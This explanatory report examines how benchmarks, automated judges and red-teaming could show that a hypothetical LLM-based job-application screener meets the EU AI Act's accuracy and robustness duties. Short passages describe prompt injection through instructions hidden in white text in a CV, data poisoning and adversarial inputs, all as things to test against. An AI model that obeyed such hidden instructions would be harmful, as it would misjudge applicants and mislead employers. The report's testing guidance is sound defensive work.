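# Can Automated Judges, Benchmarks and Red-Teaming Show That an AI System Is Accurate and Robust Enough for Regulators?

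## What does the law ask for when it requires accuracy and robustness?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements depend on risk. It bans some practices, imposes transparency duties on others, and reserves most of its requirements for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as education, law enforcement or recruitment. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by an EU product-safety law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service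 under its own name. An organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, is a deployer.

One of the provider's duties is to ensure that the system is accurate and robust enough. This duty takes only a few lines to state but has proved hard to define precisely. For example, a recruitment system might run on a large language model and handle 100,000 job applications a year. For each one, it would decide whether the applicant meets the requirements listed in the vacancy and write a reason for the decision.

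That system is high-risk. Point 4(a) of Annex III, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates, and the European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated job matching and ranking as an example. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, but the Commission says the exemption does not apply to a comparable system because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. According to *Employment Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement alone does not change the classification, so the provider cannot avoid it by leaving the final decision to a recruiter.

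### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15 sets out the duty, and the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed many parts of the Act but not this article.

Under paragraph 1, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must "perform consistently in those respects" throughout its lifecycle. A good score at launch is therefore not enough if the recruitment system reads applications badly a year later because vacancies now mention new qualifications. Recital 74, an explanatory clause at the front of the Act, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a level that is appropriate one year may be too low a few years later.

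Paragraph 2 places no duties on providers. It requires the Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology authorities (the institutes responsible for the science of measurement). It sets no deadline and does not make any resulting benchmark compulsory. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, April 2026), a legal and technical analysis of the accuracy duty, found it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks. Providers who report a benchmark score today have probably chosen the benchmark themselves.

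Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Recital 74 adds that this information should be easy to understand and free of misleading statements. Paragraph 3 mentions only accuracy, but Article 13, on information for deployers, extends the declaration to robustness and cybersecurity.

Paragraph 4 sets out what robustness requires. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings, especially when it interacts with people or other systems. For the recruitment system, these problems include CVs scanned sideways, two-column layouts that scramble the order of the text, contradictory dates, and an outage at the company that supplies the language model. The provider must take technical and organisational measures against them, which may include backup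 or fail-safe plans. "As resilient as possible" sounds stricter than the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1, and Article 15 does not explain how the two standards relate.

Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. If the recruitment system wrongly rejects people with career gaps, and the provider then trains it further on those decisions, it learns to repeat the mistake. Providers of such systems must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible.

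Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity, meaning resilience against outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. The attacks it names include data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err). Machine-learning researchers usually treat adversarial examples as a robustness problem, but the Act treats them as a cybersecurity problem. An unreadable CV therefore falls under paragraph 4, while a CV with instructions to the model hidden in white text on a white page falls, on the most natural reading, under paragraph 5. The distinction matters in practice because of a new Article 42(3). Under that provision, a high-risk system that is also subject to the EU's cybersecurity law for products with digital elements, and meets that law's conditions, is treated as satisfying Article 15's cybersecurity requirement. The provision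 does not extend to accuracy or robustness.

### What "accuracy" means here

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of outputs that are correct. The Act uses the word more broadly. The clearest definition comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to write technical standards to support the Act. It defines accuracy as the "capability of the AI system to perform the task" it was designed for. It warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which it describes as narrower and only one of several possible metrics.

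Simple arithmetic shows why the Commission distinguishes between the two. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well, despite being useless. Job applications pose a less severe version of the same problem. Suppose that three systems each screen the 100,000 applicants, of whom 10,000 meet the requirements. A system's recall is the share of qualified applicants it accepts, and its precision is the share of accepted applicants who are qualified.

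| System | Qualified people accepted | Unqualified people accepted | Correct decisions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% | none to compute |
| System A | 9,000 | 5,000 | 94% | 90% | 64% |
| System B | 5,000 | 1,000 | 94% | 50% | 83% |

A and B have the same statistical accuracy, but B turns away 4,000 more qualified people than A. An employer who reads "94% accurate" in the instructions for use could not tell which one it had bought.

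The written reason can be wrong even when the decision is right. The system may correctly reject an applicant who lacks a required degree, but explain that she has no driving licence when her CV lists one. A count of correct decisions would include this as a success, but it is a failure under the Commission's definition because giving a true reason is part of the task.

Under the request, the standards bodies must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their accuracy metrics and levels, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For robustness, the standards bodies need only write specifications that cover everything in Article 15(4). Robustness therefore means the ability to keep performing despite errors, faults, inconsistencies or unusual inputs.

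### Who sets the number?

Neither Article 15 nor Article 9, on risk management, contains a percentage, error rate or other numerical threshold. The omission is deliberate, because EU product laws generally state the result that a manufacturer must achieve and leave the technical detail to standards, so that the law does not become outdated as technology changes. The wording is still supposed to be precise enough for authorities to judge compliance where no standard exists. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that "appropriate" is easy to judge without a standard. They identify four choices that the law leaves to the provider, each of which involves a view about whose errors matter.

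The provider begins by choosing metrics. Counting correct decisions treats a wrongly rejected applicant and a wrongly accepted one as equally bad, which the applicant and the employer may well dispute. If the provider uses several metrics, it must also decide whether to merge them and how. A common way to merge precision *P* and recall *R* is the F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Here β sets the balance between precision and recall, and a value below 1 favours precision. With β = 1, System A in the table scores 0.75 and System B 0.63. With β = 0.5, B leads by 0.74 to 0.68. The ranking therefore depends on a parameter that few readers of a test report would think to question. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the effect of β is not linear, so an outsider would struggle to infer the priorities behind a score. They consider it more transparent to report the metrics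 separately. Annex IV of the Act, on technical documentation, requires accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, but it does not require separate metrics.

Next, the provider needs to choose test data. A sample may match the applicant pool by sex and by ethnicity separately and still contain too few Black women to show how the system treats them. Finally, the provider needs a pass mark. A human recruiter seems a natural comparison, but the provider has to decide whether to use the average recruiter or the best one. A pass mark that is acceptable for a tool that only sorts files for later reading might be too low for one whose rejections are final.

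Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude from this that uniform thresholds cannot work for a law that covers so many uses. This is convincing for the Act as a whole, but less so as a claim about every use it covers. The standardisation request calls for metrics and "suitably defined levels" specific to certain systems, where justified, so a standard for a narrow task could still include a numerical threshold.

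In the meantime, the provider has to set its own pass mark. Article 9(8), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires testing before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The provider must therefore choose the pass mark before it runs the tests. If the recruitment company decides in March that its system may reject at most 5% of qualified applicants, and the tests in April show 8%, the system has failed.

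The article does not define "probabilistic thresholds", and the phrase can be read in at least two ways. Suppose the provider sets a maximum failure rate of 2.5% and sees 20 failures in 1,000 tests. If the threshold applies to the observed rate, which is 2%, the system passes. If the provider must be 95% confident that the true rate is below the threshold, the system fails, because 20 failures in 1,000 tests are compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. The second reading fits the word "probabilistic" better, but the wording allows either.

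Article 9(5) also requires that the risk remaining after all the precautions be "judged to be acceptable", a judgement that no test can make. The paragraph does not specify who makes it. The provider will do so first, and an authority or outside assessor may later review the provider's judgement.

### When the duties begin

None of these requirements applies yet. The original Act would have applied them to Annex III uses, including recruitment, from 2 August 2026, and to AI systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws in Annex I a year later. The Digital Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July, entered into force on 27 July. It moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Union said it delayed the requirements because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were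 slow to be set up. Commentary from before July 2026 gives other dates. For example, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues have fines starting in August 2027.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system released before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A recruitment company could therefore release its product in November 2027 and stay outside Article 15 as long as it did not significantly change the design. It is less clear how long a product that depends on a fast-changing language model can go without a significant change.

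### Three tools, and what separates measurement from assurance

Providers who want to show that a system is good enough mostly offer three kinds of evidence.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. For the recruitment system, it might consist of 1,000 past applications, each labelled with the correct decision, and the score would be the share of decisions the system gets right.

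An automated judge is a language model that scores or classifies the outputs of an AI system. It is attractive when there is no simple answer key or when human marking would cost too much, as with 100,000 written reasons a year. The judge receives the vacancy, the application and the reason, and classifies the reason as sound or unsound.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. Testers might hide instructions in a CV, or reword an honest one until the system's decision changes. They often summarise the results as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test goals, where they judge that the attack worked.

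Automated judges, benchmarks and red-teaming all produce measurements. A measurement estimates a defined quantity, such as a failure rate, from observations and includes the uncertainty of that estimate. If a system fails 20 of 1,000 randomly drawn tests, its estimated failure rate is 2%, with a standard 95% interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%. For the recruitment system, that would mean somewhere between 1,300 and 3,100 wrong decisions a year.

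Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about the system, such as that it will fail acceptably rarely, holds in its conditions of use. To justify that claim, the provider needs grounds for believing that the 1,000 test applications resemble the 100,000 real ones, and that whoever marked the failures, human or machine, marked them correctly. It also needs grounds for believing that applicants will not learn to exploit the system, and that the system will still behave next spring as it did when tested. Finally, it must defend the view that some 2,000 wrong decisions a year are tolerable, even though the job applicants who bear them had no say. More test items would narrow the interval but would not resolve any of these questions.

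The Act requires both measurements and claims that go beyond them. Testing against a threshold under Article 9(8) and reporting a figure in the instructions for use are measurements. Article 15(1) requires consistent performance over the lifecycle, which involves a claim about the future. Article 9(5) requires residual risk to be acceptable, which involves a claim about how much risk people should have to accept. Measurements can support these last two claims but cannot establish them on their own.

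### The duties on the recruitment system

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026), a collaboration between Italian universities and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV down into a checklist of 94 items and 488 guiding questions. These show what a provider of this kind of product would have to write down. The checklist is written for a recruitment system that uses another company's language model to read, score and rank applications, with human recruiters making the final decision. The system in the example here itself decides whether an applicant meets the requirements, so its provider would have more to explain under Article 14, on human oversight. The table pairs the checklist's questions on testing, accuracy and robustness with what they could mean for that system.

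| Provision | What Punzi and colleagues ask | What it could mean for the recruitment system |
|---|---|---|
| 9(8) | Which metrics and probabilistic thresholds apply, and why do they suit the purpose? | Fix the highest tolerable share of qualified applicants rejected before testing starts |
| 15(1) | What is the threshold for appropriate accuracy, and what keeps performance there? | Justify that share and measure again after every model update |
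| 15(2) | Are there EU-approved benchmarks? If not, what justifies the provider's own? | Show that the test applications resemble real ones |
| 15(3) | Can deployers and recruiters understand the declared accuracy? | State in plain words how many qualified people the system misses |
| 15(4) | Which faults has the provider tested for, including faults in other companies' systems? | Try damaged files, odd layouts and an unannounced change in the supplier's model |
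| 15(5) | What protects the system against manipulated inputs? | Test CVs that contain hidden text |

The checklist sometimes goes beyond the law. Its item on Article 15(2) requires the provider's benchmark to match standards that the Commission recognises, although that paragraph gives a task only to the Commission. It also requires a numerical threshold for robustness, which Article 15 does not mention. Both may be good practice, but omitting them would not by itself put a provider in breach. Punzi and colleagues leave an empirical evaluation of the toolkit to future work, so it is a careful reading of the Act but not yet a proven route to compliance.

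Other articles also apply to this evidence. Article 10 governs the quality of the test data, and the checklist includes whether the sample is large enough for reliable results within each group of applicants. Article 12 requires automatic logs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, so a false written reason is a substantive defect.

This provider's greatest difficulty is that it is legally responsible for the finished system but did not build the language model at its centre. The model's developer must give the provider only the fairly general documentation described in Annex XII of the Act. The fuller account in Annex XI, which covers training methods and the reasons for design choices, goes to the authorities. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on any further information and technical access, and the Digital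 Omnibus has made breaches of that duty finable. Punzi and colleagues still expect gaps, because model developers can invoke trade secrets and hold most of the bargaining power. The provider therefore has to rely heavily on testing the system from outside, by submitting applications and examining the outputs.

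## When does a benchmark score measure accuracy at the real task?

Suppose the recruitment company collects 1,000 past applications, labels each with the correct decision, and finds that its system gets 900 right. The company wants to put "90% accurate" in the instructions for use. Whether it can depends on the score's validity, the degree to which the score supports the conclusion drawn from it.

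A score can be valid for one conclusion but not another. Those 900 correct decisions might be good evidence that the system can read typed CVs for office jobs, but weak evidence that it can screen nurses. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made this point about psychological tests in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the evaluator measured.

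### From a broad idea to a score

A benchmark starts from a broad idea, here "good at screening applicants", and ends with a number. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in between in *Position*, a paper on what AI evaluators can learn from the social sciences. The evaluator begins with everything people might mean by the phrase (the background concept) and narrows it to an explicit definition in terms of things one can observe (systematization). The evaluator then turns the definition into measurement instruments, such as test items, labelling guidelines and scoring rules (operationalization), and applies them to data to obtain measurements.

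People mean different things by good screening. An employer may want whoever will do the job best, while an applicant may care more about a fair hearing. The system in the example only has to check applicants against the vacancy and give a true reason, but even this task must be defined more precisely. If a vacancy asks for five years' experience, do six years of half-time work count? May the system infer a driving licence from a job as a van driver? Two evaluators who answered these questions differently could give the same system different scores without either making a mistake.

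Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often write test items without first precisely defining the broad idea they want to measure. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping by language models. Neither defines a stereotype precisely enough to settle whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own views. A provider that asked five recruiters to mark CVs as "suitable" or "unsuitable" would have the same problem. A written definition also makes it easier for outsiders to object. A trade union could dispute a written rule about half-time work, but would struggle to find that rule in a test program's code.

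The definition should include the population. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* suggests phrasing every measurement as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For the recruitment system, this could be the share of wrong decisions among all the applications for office jobs that Irish employers will use it to process. Phrasing the measurement this way makes it obvious if the test applications all came from one large client in one month.

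The choice of labels can also change what the score measures. The cheapest labels are the decisions recruiters made at the time, but a score based on them measures agreement with those recruiters. If they tended to reject people with career gaps, a system that did the same would score higher. Fresh labels from people following written guidelines cost more but are closer to the definition.

Scoring can introduce its own errors. If the scoring program looks for the word "eligible" and the system writes "meets all requirements", the program marks a correct decision as wrong. The provider needs human markers or an automated judge to score the written reasons, and either can make mistakes.

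### Four things to check

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a criterion, which can be measured directly, from claims about a construct, which is abstract. The claim that a system "makes the correct decision on applications" is about a criterion, once someone has defined "correct". If the provider claimed instead that the system "has good judgement of people", which is a construct, it would need evidence that the test measures judgement rather than, say, a preference for long CVs. The recruitment provider is in a fairly good position because it can test the task it makes claims about. It still has to establish content validity and, if the system will be used in settings that differ from the test, external validity.

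Content validity means that the test covers the relevant cases. A set of 1,000 applications has poor content validity if it includes no scanned CVs, foreign qualifications or people returning from parental leave, when real applications include all of these. The provider can check by listing the kinds of application it expects and counting how many of each the test contains.

A benchmark result has external validity if it carries over to other settings. A test on office vacancies might not predict how well a system performs for a hospital, where job requirements refer to professional registers and clinical grades. Wallach and colleagues say that evaluators should re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. This is difficult for a company that sells one product to hundreds of employers, whose applicants may differ from those in the test.

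A score has criterion validity if it agrees with, or predicts, an outside standard that people already have reason to trust. To check this, the provider could compare the system's decisions with those of a panel of expert recruiters who have ample time, or see whether test scores predict the errors that auditors later find. Criterion validity matters most when a provider relies on someone else's score. Suppose the supplier of the language model advertises a high score on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. That score would be evidence about screening only if the provider could show that models with higher GPQA scores also make fewer screening errors.

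Reliability is the consistency of results when someone repeats a measurement. Two systems could both average 90% accuracy over many runs on the same 1,000 job applications. One might get the same 900 right every time, while the other has a 90% chance of being right about each application on each run. If the second system wrongly rejected a qualified applicant, an identical CV would probably get through on the next try. Neither the average nor a single run of the test would show this difference between the systems.

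*New Report*, a February 2026 summary of research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. One task consists of word problems about simple tables, and the other of judging whether logical statements are valid. The models answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions.

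### What two reviews of benchmarks found

Many published benchmarks fall short on these points. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences held between 2018 and 2024, using keywords to narrow them to 2,189. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to screen out most of those, and 29 experts then chose and reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models.

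| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability under test | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| At least some items sampled at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were of disputed concepts, such as "harmlessness". Many benchmarks used test items chosen for convenience, with 12.3% using only readily accessible datasets and another 27.0% using them for part of the test. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with mathematics exams that forbid calculators. These exams use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers.

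The percentages are approximate. When second reviewers checked 46 of the articles, their agreement with the first averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it offers no direct evidence about private test sets like the recruitment provider's, though it would be optimistic to assume those are better.

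Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to define the ability they want to measure, isolate it from other skills, sample representative items, examine any reused data, plan for contamination, report statistical uncertainty, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. They apply this checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for that kind of mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating the score as evidence of logical reasoning. The checklist would also suit the recruitment provider, since the provider's test has a similarly narrow purpose.

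Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. They work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, but write in their own names. They group the criticisms into nine problems, including poor documentation, commercial pressure and risks that no test designer has thought of. Because they looked for critical papers, their review shows what can go wrong with benchmarks but not how often it does.

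One of their examples is a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to detect the drain. Without those images, its performance fell by more than 20%. It would have been of little use to doctors looking for untreated patients. A recruitment system could similarly learn that successful applicants tend to use a certain CV template, and score well until it was used by an employer whose applicants had different templates.

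Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks cannot currently give policymakers the assurances they want, either alone or as the main evidence. They call for standard ways to judge whether a benchmark can be trusted, which they consider more necessary than standard benchmarks. Such methods would help under Article 15, because a provider that builds its own test has to persuade an authority that the test is sound.

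### Contamination, wrong labels and saturation

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test items or close copies of them. The model may then recall the answers without being able to do the task. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on programming problems from the website Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later. Bean and colleagues note that models also do noticeably worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, and think contamination is the likely reason. In October 2024, another study found that only 9 of 30 models came with a report on how much their training data overlapped with the test data.

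One remedy is to keep test data secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST now has a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. The recruitment provider can keep its test data secret more easily because its job applications are not public, but it should check that its language model supplier does not train on what customers submit.

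A provider can overuse its own test even if the test is secret. Suppose it writes 20 versions of the system's instructions, each giving the system a true accuracy of 90%, and tries them all on the same 1,000 applications. If their errors were independent, the highest-scoring version would score about 91.8% on average, purely by luck. In practice the versions would share many errors, so the inflation would be smaller. The provider can avoid this inflation by choosing a version on one set of applications and measuring its accuracy on another.

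Wrong labels distort scores even when nobody has seen the test in advance. If 4% of the labels are wrong, a perfect system scores only 96%. A system whose true accuracy is 90% scores about 87% if its errors are unrelated to those in the labels. If the system makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels, its score can be too high instead, which is the greater worry for a system trained on recruiters' past decisions.

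NIST found signs of a labelling problem in GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 recent language models. Models and people may have trouble with different questions, but NIST also raises the possibility that the ratings are wrong even for people. Although this finding concerns difficulty ratings rather than the answer key, the same analysis can help the recruitment provider find bad labels. If several otherwise good systems "fail" on the same application, someone should recheck its label.

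A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. Eriksson and colleagues found notably high scores on widely used safety benchmarks in early 2025. Saturation is not necessarily a problem for regulation. If the recruitment system gets 990 out of 1,000 representative applications right, the provider has learned something valuable about it, even if every competitor gets the same score. The score is misleading if the applications are easier than real ones, or if the labels contain so many errors that the remaining 1% is mostly noise.

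### How uncertain is 90%?

Even with representative applications and perfect labels, another 1,000 applications would give a slightly different score. When each decision is simply right or wrong, the usual margin for a 95% interval is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of correct decisions and *n* is the number of test items. For 90% correct on 1,000 applications, this comes to 1.9 percentage points either way, so the interval runs from about 88% to 92%.

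Figures calculated from only part of the test are much less certain. Recall counts only qualified applicants. The table assumes, as in the earlier example, that one applicant in ten is qualified, so recall is calculated from 100 people.

| Figure, if the observed value is 90% | Applications behind it | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for all applicants | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |
| Recall for all applicants | 100 | ±5.9 points |
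| Accuracy for a subgroup | 50 | ±8.3 points |

The formula is rough for small samples. The Wilson interval, which suits them better, gives a range of 79% to 96% for the subgroup, so the system's accuracy there could be poor or excellent. Someone worried about discrimination would want to know recall within the subgroup, but that figure would be based on about five people, too few to support any conclusion. To measure accuracy for a subgroup as precisely as for the whole, the provider would need about 1,000 applications from that subgroup, however small its share of all applicants.

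The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which they often are not. Suppose the 1,000 applications come from 20 vacancies, with 50 applications each. If the system misreads one vacancy's requirements, it may get dozens of applications wrong at once. The test then contains less information than 1,000 unrelated applications would. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

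design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of items in each cluster, and *ρ* (rho) measures how similar results within a cluster are, from 0 (no more similar than chance) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 50 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. The 1,000 applications then give only as much information as about 170 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.9 points to 4.5. Taking five applications from each of 200 vacancies would reduce it to 2.2 points with the same number of labels.

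The width of the interval also depends on which kind of accuracy it describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions from which they might have been drawn. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test's questions are treated as only a sample of that wider set. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models that clearly differed in benchmark accuracy did not clearly differ in generalized accuracy.

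Article 15 concerns performance in use, so the recruitment provider needs generalized accuracy. The formula above gives a valid margin for it if the items are independent. Running each application several times would narrow the interval somewhat by averaging out the system's inconsistency, but it would not be a substitute for testing new applications. No formula can ensure that the "similar questions" are the ones future applicants will pose.

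Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators state which accuracy they are estimating and what they assume. They also demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the evaluator estimates both from the results. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this technique gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to a plain average, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. Such a model can also account for clustering by including a term for each vacancy.

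### NIST's guidance and its status

NIST released AI 800-3 as a completed report on 19 February 2026. Its companion, AI 800-2, gives practical advice on running automated benchmarks. NIST announced AI 800-2 as an initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run tests, and analyse and report results. In it, NIST asks evaluators to define what they want to find out before they select a benchmark. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful where time, expertise or money is short.

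The NIST draft focuses on capabilities, although it says that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective. Their argument is sound for recruitment, because an applicant's chances should not depend on which run of the system processes her CV.

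Both NIST documents are voluntary and have no legal force in the EU. International guidance leaves even more to the provider. The EU belongs to NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes that completed its first best-practice document in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That document (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to build an evaluation or how to interpret the results, the two stages where validity is most at risk. NIST has since drafted a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations, as ANSI (2026), the US standards institute, reported in August.

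### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful despite these weaknesses. Anyone with the items and the scoring rule can repeat a test and compare systems on the same questions. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a new training method that improves scores on several benchmarks tends to help on new, real-world tasks as well. Benchmarks are also cheap enough to run after every change to a system.

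A fixed test set is especially good for detecting regressions, where an update makes a system worse. Suppose the supplier updates the language model, and accuracy on the same 1,000 applications drops from 90% to 88%. If the two scores came from different sets of applications, the difference would have a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the drop could easily be chance. With the same applications, the provider can count the decisions that changed. If 30 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the margin of error is about 1.2 points, and the drop is probably real. The provider can detect the drop this way even if the applications are not quite representative and the estimate of overall accuracy is therefore somewhat off.

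Wallach and colleagues consider the objection that current evaluations "kind of work" and that everyone uses them. They reply that this is no longer enough now that people use AI systems in more and more real settings. Both sides have a point. Developers can use a rough test to choose between versions, but a figure in the instructions for use has to mean something to an employer who has never seen the test.

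### When a score can support a declared accuracy level

The provider should first write the accuracy claim it wants to put in the instructions for use, then design a test that can support it. Before testing, it needs to define a correct decision in writing. It also needs a random sample of applications from the kinds of employer that will buy the product. At least two people should label a share of the applications independently, so that their disagreements reveal unclear rules. For the final test, the provider should use applications that it did not use to build or tune the system, and it should test the version that customers will receive, including the supplier's language model. If any of these is missing, the provider can still report the score but needs to narrow the claim to match, for example by declaring an accuracy level only for office vacancies if those are all it tested.

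Reporting needs the same care. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviewed recommendations from 52 studies of AI evaluation, found agreement that communication and reporting are weak areas. Suppose that the recruitment system wrongly rejected 10 of the 100 qualified applicants in the test and wrongly accepted 90 of the 900 others. A more useful declaration than "90% accurate" would be:

> We tested version 3.2 on 1,000 applications for 200 office vacancies in Ireland, all in English. It made the correct decision in 90% of cases (95% interval: 88% to 92%). It rejected 10% of qualified applicants (interval: 6% to 17%). Half of the applicants it accepted did not meet the requirements. We had too few applicants over 60 to measure accuracy for them separately.

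The declaration also shows that this system, despite being 90% accurate, would miss the 5% limit on rejecting qualified applicants from the earlier example.

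## How often are automated judges wrong?

The sample declaration covers the recruitment system's decisions but not its written reasons. Checking 100,000 reasons a year by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 8,000 hours. The provider will therefore probably leave most of this work to an automated judge, and will need to know how often that judge is wrong.

Automated judges have no general error rate. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), GPT-5 judged whether computer programs would pass their tests and was wrong about 3% of the time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four judges built to detect harmful text were wrong almost half the time on a difficult set of outputs from language models under attack.

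### How a judge works

A judge is usually a general-purpose language model with a written prompt. For the recruitment system's reasons, the prompt might be:

> Read the vacancy, the application and the reason for the decision. Answer "unsound" if the reason makes a false statement about the applicant or relies on a requirement that is not in the vacancy. Otherwise answer "sound". Explain your answer before you give it.

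A program then extracts the verdict from the reply and adds it to the count.

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared nine widely used judge prompts. All nine contain instructions to score or compare answers, and five list criteria. Only two call for an explanation, and only one has the model work out its own answer first.

The criteria form the rubric, and a judge can apply them in several ways. In direct assessment, the judge gives one output a score, such as 7 out of 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two outputs. In rubric-based evaluation, as Pombal and colleagues call it, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion separately. A pairwise comparison could show that version 3.2 of the recruitment system writes better reasons than version 3.1, even if both write bad ones. To estimate how many reasons are unsound, the provider needs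 a verdict on each reason.

Developers can also give the judge a correct answer to compare with, called a reference answer. This works best when a question has one right answer. Two recruiters might write different but equally sound reasons for rejecting the same applicant, so a reference answer would probably help the judge less than a list of the requirements the applicant fails to meet.

Zheng and colleagues popularised automated judging in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human votes on which of two answers is better. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues found GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Developers still often cite a similar agreement rate to defend a judge.

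### Why 94% agreement can mean little

To check a judge, developers have people label a sample of the same outputs and compare the two sets of labels. Suppose that recruiters and a judge both assess 1,000 written reasons, with these results:

| | Judge: sound | Judge: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recruiters: sound** | 920 | 20 | 940 |
| **Recruiters: unsound** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
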